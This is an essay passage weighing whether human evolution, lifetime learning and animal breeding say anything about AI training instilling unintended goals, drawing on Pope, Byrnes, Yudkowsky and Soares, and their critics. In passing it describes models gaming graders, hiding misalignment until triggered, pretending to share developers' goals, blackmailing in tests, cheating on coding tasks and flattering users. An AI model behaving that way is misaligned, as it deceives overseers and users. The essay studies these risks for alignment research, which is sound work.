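Developers who notice an unwanted tendency in a model can train it again. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) describes an attempt to automate this by having AI systems reduce ten kinds of failure in other models, including deception, flattery and giving in to users who try to get around safety rules. The automated researchers proposed training methods and data, looked at the results on public tests, and tried again.

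According to Anthropic, whose model Claude did the work, the automated researchers found a fix for all ten failures that did not make the models less capable. The best methods also improved results on tests the researchers had not seen and in long simulated conversations with a user who was trying to provoke misbehaviour. They still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. For deception, the automated researchers closed 85% of the gap between the model's original score and a perfect one, while human researchers closed 20%. At those rates, a model that started at 60 out of 100 would reach 94 with the automated researchers' method and 68 with the human researchers' method.

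These results suggest that a bad tendency produced by training need not be permanent. But they measure behaviour under test, and a model that aims at the grader could score better by learning more about what graders punish, without any change in its goal. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) similarly warns that when misbehaviour has spread from a narrow kind of training, common remedies can hide it, so that it appears only when something in the context triggers it. Developers could use Højmark's method to check for this. If a corrected model remained honest after reading that graders reward deception, they would have more reason to think that they had changed its goal.

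## Whether the human case tells us about AI training

Experiments on neural networks already show that training can produce something like an unintended goal, at least in small games. This evidence doesn't depend on the human case, so the human case is useful here only if it adds something to the experiments. In *The Standard Analogy*, a fictional dialogue about AI risk, the pessimist Doomimir says human evolution matters because it is "our only example" of an outer search that produced a general intelligence. Simplicia, the optimist, is unimpressed because she asked for evidence about AI and he gave her a comparison with another field, one she has been hearing for fifteen years.

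The argument's fourth premise is that training may do to neural networks what selection did to people. Its critics and defenders disagree even about which part of AI development resembles natural selection.

### Training, or the design of the learner

Yudkowsky, Soares and Hubinger's team compare natural selection with the training of a network. Quintin Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, compares training with a single human lifetime, in which a brain learns from its own pleasures, pains and mistakes. In his comparison, natural selection corresponds to the earlier stage of setting up the learner. The alignment researchers Alex Turner and Steven Byrnes also compare training with a lifetime.

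In *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, Byrnes uses the example of a program that learns to play Pac-Man. The genome corresponds to the code that trains and runs the player, and an adult human corresponds to the trained player. Evolution corresponds at most to an automated search over a few settings in the code.

| In the human case | If selection resembles training | If selection resembles design |
|---|---|---|
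| Natural selection | Gradient descent | The choice of training code and reward |
| Genetic fitness | The loss or reward | What the designer wants |
| Pleasure in sugar and sex | The trained system's goal | The reward during training |
| A person's lifetime | Use after training | Training |
| An adult's values | What the system pursues in use | The trained system's goals |

The gap between fitness and human desires is an inner misalignment if selection resembles training. If selection instead resembles a developer designing the reward, it is an outer misalignment, like the gap between what the developer wants and the reward she writes down. Inner misalignment would then be a gap between what rewards a person and what that person values.

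People also don't always want what would reward them. Most have heard that heroin feels wonderful and do not want to try it. Turner summed this up in the title of a 2022 essay, *Reward is not the optimization target*. Reward strengthens the habits and thoughts that led to it, but the learner need not come to want the reward itself. Comparing AI training to a human lifetime therefore predicts that a trained system's goals will depend on its reward together with whatever happened during training, not that the system will want the reward.

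Pope stresses that a brain updating itself twice a second makes about 1.2 billion updates in 20 years, while natural selection makes one small adjustment to the species' genes. None of the brain's updates depends directly on fitness. Nobody trains AI systems this way, by running billions of steps of learning, deleting the learner and then slightly adjusting the code for the next one. Researchers have tried two-level searches, but Pope doubts that an efficient one would ever have such a large disparity between its levels.

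Pope also denies that modern people learned in one environment and then acted in another. The brain of a woman born in 2000 learned in a world that already had condoms and ice cream. He regards ancient and modern humans as separate training runs of the same system on different data, so he is not surprised that they behave differently.

This point about upbringing is right, but it doesn't cover every case, since many of the women who began taking the pill in the 1960s had grown up without it. Pope could answer that adults go on learning. Another critic was not reassured by the idea of separate runs. If a system's goals depend on the details of its training, and developers change the methods and data for each new system, each one could end up with different goals. Pope was baffled by this and asked where else a system's goals could come from.

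In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) make the related argument that developers control a network more directly than selection controls behaviour. They founded Mechanize, an AI company, and wrote the essay partly to answer critics who say that their work will destroy the world. Gradient descent adjusts every parameter in a network, whereas selection can reach behaviour only through the genome, which contains nothing that an organism learns during its life. They compare selection to training an algorithm that itself trains a network. The quirks of that network might be hard to predict from the criterion used to train the algorithm, but we would learn very little from this about a network that developers train directly.

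Their example is a child who grows up where everyone thinks it immoral to lend money at interest. They say the child will very likely come to think so too, and conclude that "you do get what you train for". But some medieval merchants who grew up in such a culture charged interest anyway, disguising it as a fee for exchanging currency. Children's values also depend partly on what they are born with. Byrnes traces people's strongest values to inborn social instincts, and a developer who wanted AI training to be as reliable would have to supply something that served the same function as those instincts.

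Learning within a human lifetime is closer to the mechanism of AI training than evolution is. Rewards act on the brain as it learns, and genes cannot specify most of what it learns. On this comparison, our taste for sugar and our use of contraception are more evidence about the difficulty of choosing a reward than about gradient descent. They are still relevant to AI training, because developers also have to choose rewards.

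### A designer who comes back later

Byrnes accepts the comparison with a lifetime but still finds grounds for concern. He imagines a demigod called Ev, who designed humans 100,000 years ago and wanted each of them to have as much genetic fitness as possible, given how the others behaved. She gave them brains that learn and added rewards, such as pain to make them avoid injury and pleasure in sweetness, stronger when they were hungry, to make them eat. She tested groups of them in Africa, adjusted the design, and left.

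When Ev returns in 2025, her rewards are all still in place. People still like sweet things and dislike pain. But some of them care intensely about the position of Jupiter in the sky. A drive she installed to make them explore their surroundings now keeps them indoors, exploring video games. They have also begun to alter her design, taking Ozempic if they dislike their appetite and Adderall if they dislike how their attention works.

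Byrnes thinks the new products tend to trigger the old rewards more strongly and directly than earlier ones did. Individuals often resist, but the culture drifts toward these products over time. He expects artificial friends to put the same pressure on social instincts, and thinks an AI with similar instincts could drift as people have.

Ev's story supports only the claim that a designer who understands every reward she installs may still fail to foresee what her creatures will care about. Her surprise doesn't show that her project failed. She might be delighted or appalled by what she found, depending on what she had wanted, and since she is fictional, nobody can say which.

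Some of the surprises were surely predictable. In *The Standard Analogy*, Simplicia thinks aliens who watched early humans could have guessed that civilised ones would care about sex, sugar and fun, and not about gene frequencies. That seems right for sugar, but it seems unlikely that the aliens could have predicted astrology. Byrnes hopes developers will foresee more than Ev did, but he notes that a system able to invent new technology will have options its developers never thought of.

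Another important difference, according to Byrnes, is that Ev was away for 100,000 years, whereas developers can watch their systems and intervene. But he doubts that testing before release can give much confidence. He has seen a great deal of human behaviour and can look into at least one human mind, yet he is still radically uncertain what humanity will be like in future.

Pope rejects this use of evolution as well. He argues that what leads programmers to choose one learning set-up over another has almost nothing in common with what shaped the human reward function, so the human result is no evidence of how well programmers will choose. This seems too strong. Ev's difficulty comes from the number of situations a reward has to cover, and programmers face that difficulty whatever their reasons for choosing a reward.

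### Knowing what people value

Language models first learn from an enormous amount of human writing. By the time developers start to shape their goals by rewarding them for being helpful, they can already describe in detail what people value. Our ancestors, by contrast, had no concept of genetic fitness, so selection could not give them a motive to pursue it.

A goal that used such a concept might carry over well to new situations. Byrnes, summarising the optimists, says he has no idea how to make a super-plague but is firmly against making one. If developers can give a system human preferences, those preferences will cover many things that nobody yet knows how to do.

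Understanding what selection rewards can lead to more than one kind of motive, however. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith compares people who value genetic fitness for its own sake, people who value something that goes along with it, and people who value it only as a means. Suppose an emperor confiscates the estate of any family with fewer than eight children. One father has eight because he wants as many descendants as possible. Another adores babies. A third has no interest in children but wants to keep his land. All three look the same in the emperor's census. If the emperor repeals the law, the third father's successors will stop at one child. If someone invents a perfect artificial baby, the second father's successors may have no children at all.

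Of the second and third fathers, only the third needs to understand the law. Early humans, with their separate desires for sex, food and infants, could only be like the second. A language model could be like any of the three. It might want people to do well, want some sign of this such as their approval, or behave well because it expects this to serve some other end. Its understanding allows it to have the goal that developers want, but also to pretend to have it, which no early human could have done with natural selection.

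In *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, an online supplement to their book, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that understanding a motive doesn't require having it. A person can predict what a drunk person will say without getting drunk, and a system can understand or imitate friendliness without becoming friendly. Yudkowsky had argued in *AGI Ruin* that training corrects false beliefs, because they lead to wrong predictions, but does not correct a goal that merely happens to fit the training examples.

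Developers can connect what a model understands with what it does, though their success looks partial. A model can recognise that a user in distress is expressing an irrational belief, and it often responds by gently questioning the belief. Sometimes it agrees with the delusion instead, probably because its training also rewarded it for pleasing people. The fact that no ancestor had the concept of fitness is therefore a reason to expect AI training to go better than evolution did, but we can't predict from it which of the three fathers a given model will resemble. The experiments on OpenAI's o3, in which the model's behaviour increasingly followed what it believed the grader wanted, are more direct evidence on that.

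### Breeding as a closer comparison

AI developers choose the data and the rewards, test their systems in varied conditions, and retrain them. In natural selection, nobody examines the resulting population and changes the process if they dislike it. Several writers therefore think AI training is more like animal breeding than natural selection. One alignment researcher argues that humans bred to be friendly and to accept correction would quite likely show both traits across the whole range of present human behaviour. He thinks that if the smartest of these friendly humans carefully ran the breeding programme at every stage, it might fail only at a level of ability far beyond ours.

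Dogs are the usual example. Compared with wolves, they have smaller adrenal glands and lower levels of stress hormones, and many breeds rarely attack people unprovoked. Simplicia, in *The Standard Analogy*, expects that dogs bred for both intelligence and loyalty would still be roughly loyal as they became smarter than us, though she would prefer not to try it.

One defender of the comparison is less sure what such dogs would want, and suggests they might build themselves ideal owners, more attentive and playful than any person, and lose interest in their human owners. As with the tame foxes, the breeder would have been happy to breed from either a dog that loves being with people or one that wants people to do well.

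Breeding can also go wrong when the breeder chooses the wrong test. Doomimir gives the example of breeders who selected the hens that laid the most eggs in a shared coop, and got aggressive hens that made their neighbours less productive. He also cites insects selected for small populations, which ate one another's larvae instead of breeding more slowly as expected. Simplicia answers that such results surprise only people who haven't thought carefully about what they are selecting for. The hen example supports her, because when the geneticist William Muir selected whole cages of hens by their combined performance in the 1990s, the birds became more peaceful and laid more eggs.

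She also thinks that gradient descent gives developers much finer control than any breeder has. Language models speak perfect English, and nobody could breed an animal to do that. Selection acts on the overall result of an entire life, and many different sets of desires can produce the same result. Developers can supply billions of examples of the right response, and each example rules out some of the networks that would have responded differently.

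The main reply is that even a great deal of selection doesn't determine traits it doesn't test. A tiger's bright orange coat is obvious to us, but its prey can barely tell orange from green, so selection never worked against the colour. Developers may likewise be unable to see some feature of their systems, and selection on visible behaviour would leave that feature free to vary. Breeders have the advantage of starting with an animal whose basic nature they know, yet they still could not produce pugs and bulldogs without breathing problems.

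Some people who share the worry about AI consider this reply incomplete. Training favours simple solutions, so it doesn't pick at random among the many networks that would pass a given test. Draxler and colleagues found in 2018 that a trained network can be gradually turned into another from a separate run without a large rise in the loss. Moschella and colleagues found in 2022 that networks trained on different data can develop internal representations so similar that one network can use another's. On this view, training is a fairly regular process that people can study. Yudkowsky and Soares, by contrast, write that an AI's preferences might be so chaotic that a second attempt would give a different result.

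The evidence on that is mixed, since repeated training runs of the same Olmo model differed a good deal in how often they misbehaved. Even a regular process can consistently produce the wrong goal. Doomimir grants that the shortest program that does a certain kind of arithmetic correctly for every number up to a googol (1 followed by 100 zeros) would probably be right for larger numbers too. But in the maze with red doors, "go to something red" may well be simpler than "go to a door". A preference for simple solutions helps developers only if the simplest solution that fits their data is the one they wanted, and they would have to check this case by case.

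The breeding comparison also bears on a dispute about competition between AI companies. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety has argued that AI systems already undergo a kind of natural selection in the market, which will give them the drives for self-preservation and dominance that evolved creatures have. The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich disagree in *The Selfish Machine*. They use the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith's framework, in which evolution can be more or less Darwinian in several respects. The more that intelligent agents direct it, the less Darwinian it becomes. AI systems survive by having traits that their makers and customers want, such as docility, so Boudry and Friederich compare them to domestic animals. Foresight Institute's *Will Humanity Be Subjugated by Superintelligent AIs?*, a summary of a talk on the same work, extends this argument even to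 a highly competitive race between companies.

Boudry nonetheless considers natural selection a danger in principle. In Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), he calls it a proven way of producing selfish and aggressive creatures, and says it works in software as well as in living things. He is more sceptical of the standard argument that a capable system would avoid shutdown whatever its goal, which he says relies on contested assumptions about how thinking and motivation are connected.

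Domestication is a good answer to Hendrycks because it shows that a competitive market need not reward selfishness. It is a weaker answer to the argument from human desires, because even when a breeder selects for a good criterion such as docility, the animal's own goal may not match it. The comparison would also stop applying to AI systems that copied themselves without supervision, since nobody would be choosing which copies to keep.

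### What one case can support

Suppose someone doesn't know how often hill-climbing produces a planner whose goals depart from the criterion, and treats every frequency from 0 to 100% as equally likely. Observing one departure should raise their probability of a departure in the next case from 1/2 to 2/3. A single case by itself justifies no larger update, and even this update assumes that the next case is of the same kind.

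Pope denies that the human case is evidence about AI training. He imagines a carmaker, EVO-Inc., whose cars sometimes explode because it uses landmines as hubcaps. Other carmakers can learn nothing from these explosions, because the landmines fully explain them and cars have no general tendency to explode. Likewise, he argues, the way evolution works fully explains why human values differ from genetic fitness, and this explanation does not apply to AI.

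Bayes' rule for updating on evidence makes his point more precise. Let T be the claim that hill-climbing has a general tendency to produce planners with departing goals, and D the observation that human goals departed from fitness. Then

odds of T after D = odds of T before D × P(D given T) / P(D given not T)

Someone who gives T a 30% probability and thinks D is ten times as likely if T is true as if it is false should raise that probability to about 81%. If they think D is only twice as likely, they should raise it to about 46%. Pope thinks evolution's peculiar two-level search made D almost certain whether or not T is true. On that view, D is about equally likely in both cases, so the probability stays at about 30%.

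One critic replied that if humans had turned out to strive consciously for genetic fitness, everyone would have counted this as good news about AI, so the actual result must be at least slightly bad news. The logic is sound, but Pope answered that such a world is nearly impossible, given how learning works, so the fact that we don't live in it is very weak evidence about AI.

Much of the evidence about human evolution favours Pope here. One life contains far too little information about what leads to descendants, and genes could hardly have pointed to the concept of fitness even if it had existed. Because of these limits, evolution would have produced creatures with appetites rather than a desire for fitness, even if gradient descent reliably installed whatever goal it rewarded. The better these limits explain human desires, the weaker those desires are as evidence about a process without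 such limits.

But part of the explanation may also apply to AI. In the simulations of evolved rewards, thirsty agents did better with a goal that differed from fitness because they were poor learners and planners, and every real network is limited in some way too. The likelihood ratio is therefore probably above 1. Nobody has a method for estimating it, so moving from 30% to 40% and moving from 30% to 60% are both defensible.

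If AI training is compared to a human lifetime rather than to evolution, each childhood is a training run, and there are more than eight billion people to study. Nearly all of them come to care about some other people, but their values otherwise vary enormously. Turner and Pope have recommended human learning as evidence about alignment for this reason, although Pope adds that being more informative than evolution is a very low bar. The runs are far from independent, since they all share nearly the same inborn reward function, and no AI developer knows how to write that function down.

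### The reviews of the 2025 book

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares rely on the human case to support a strong claim, that the preferences of a mature AI are "vanishingly unlikely to be aligned with our own, no matter how it was trained".

The economist Robin Hanson objected that this argument applies equally to our own descendants. In *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, a review published the day the book came out, he takes the book's core claim to be that a mind's selection or training tells us little about what it will want in other circumstances. By that reasoning, we can't predict what our descendants will want either, since selection and culture will change them too. If unpredictable wants made powerful successors deadly, we would have to prevent any future generation from differing much from us. Hanson doubts that past training predicts nothing and that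 our influence on AI must end early. He thinks people may have a long period in which to observe how AI systems behave and reward them accordingly.

A reply below the review compares values to an engine. Random changes to the blueprint will ruin an engine, but knowledgeable engineers can change it safely. Similarly, people who enjoy life can deliberately bring about successors who enjoy it too. With this distinction, the argument no longer condemns every kind of change, but its conclusion depends on how well AI developers understand what they are doing. Natural selection involved no understanding, so a comparison with it can't settle how much developers have. Hanson later added that the authors may see cultural change as minor beside changes in DNA. If so, they could reply that our grandchildren will at least share our inborn rewards.

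Barnett and colleagues complain that the book offers hardly any evidence from real AI systems. The book's online appendix lists six kinds of misbehaviour, including blackmail by Claude Opus 4 in tests, cheating on coding tasks, and a period in which Grok praised Hitler. Yudkowsky and Soares say that this is what one would expect from systems with "alien drives". Barnett's team answers that every item on the list is distinctly human, since people blackmail, cheat and hate one another. This answer weakens the case for calling the drives alien, but it does not show that the systems are safe. One reader of the essay pointed out that a person who became superintelligent would also be dangerous, because people want different things.

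The two sides also disagree about what friendly behaviour shows. Yudkowsky and Soares consider a chatbot's claim to be friendly very weak evidence that it is, because its developers trained it repeatedly until it made such claims. Barnett and colleagues reply that this reasoning could explain away any kindness. Someone who brings home-made cookies to the office might be planning to poison everyone, they argue, but nobody should think so without specific evidence. This comparison leaves out the training. If an office had dismissed everyone who failed to bring cookies, the cookies would be much weaker evidence of how the remaining staff felt about each other.

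Barnett's team has a stronger case when it asks for testable predictions. They wrote in November 2025 that people use AI systems in countless situations that never came up in training, and rarely if ever catch one plotting to kill everybody. The book's defence is that the danger appears only in far more powerful systems, but a theory that makes no predictions about weaker systems can't gain support from them either. The experiments on trained networks partly remedy this, because they test for unintended goals in systems that people can still examine and correct.

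Kelsey Piper, a journalist who agrees with about half of what Yudkowsky and Soares say, accepts in The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* that a superintelligent AI could destroy humanity if it wanted to. She was unsure whether developers can shape what it wants before she read their book, and she remained unsure afterwards. A chatbot will answer 4 every time she asks it for 2 + 2, so training makes some behaviour entirely reliable. She responds "maybe" to Yudkowsky and Soares's view that a good outcome requires solving a much harder problem than that.

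### Moderate drift or a clean break

Another reviewer, who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe below 25%, admires the book's use of evolution. He thinks it shows that humans turned out stranger than any sensible forecast. Nobody who knew only that selection favoured reproduction would have predicted monks who vow celibacy, or men who prefer pornography to partners.

The book makes the same point about machines with a fictional chatbot called Mink, whose makers train it to keep users talking. In the simplest version, a superintelligent Mink keeps people in cages and makes them chat with delight all day. In a version with one complication, it prefers artificial partners and has no use for humans. In a version with a different complication, strings of nonsense satisfy it more than conversation does, as opioids can satisfy people more than ordinary pleasures do.

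The human outcome so far is milder than any of these. Byrnes, summarising Jacob Cannell and Katja Grace, notes that humans have not died out, that most people still want children, and that their descendants may settle other planets. People in the Swedish registers had 1.7 children on average, though having five or more would have left them more descendants. A developer whose system achieved a third of what she had hoped for would be disappointed, but her project would not have ended as Mink's did.

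That comparison may be too comforting, because no human project can last long unless people keep having children. This limits how far a lasting human society can depart from fitness, whatever its members come to want. An AI that could repair and power itself would not depend on human welfare in the same way, so only its own goals and people's efforts to stop it would limit how far it departed from what its developers wanted.

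In *The Standard Analogy*, Doomimir and Simplicia also disagree about how bad a partial departure would be. Doomimir supposes that an acceptable future requires 100 bits of information about the right goals, so that only about one possible goal in 10³⁰ would do. He thinks pushing networks towards human-like behaviour might supply a few of those bits, and compares it to trying to recover Shakespeare's lost plays with a program that imitates the surviving ones. Simplicia wonders whether the target is so small. If the program produced a plausible approximation of a lost play, she suggests, it might not matter much that some of the lines were different. We can't learn from human evolution which of them is right. When people have two fewer children, the shortfall by evolution's measure is exactly two children, but nobody knows how quickly the future gets worse for people as an AI's goals move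 away from theirs.
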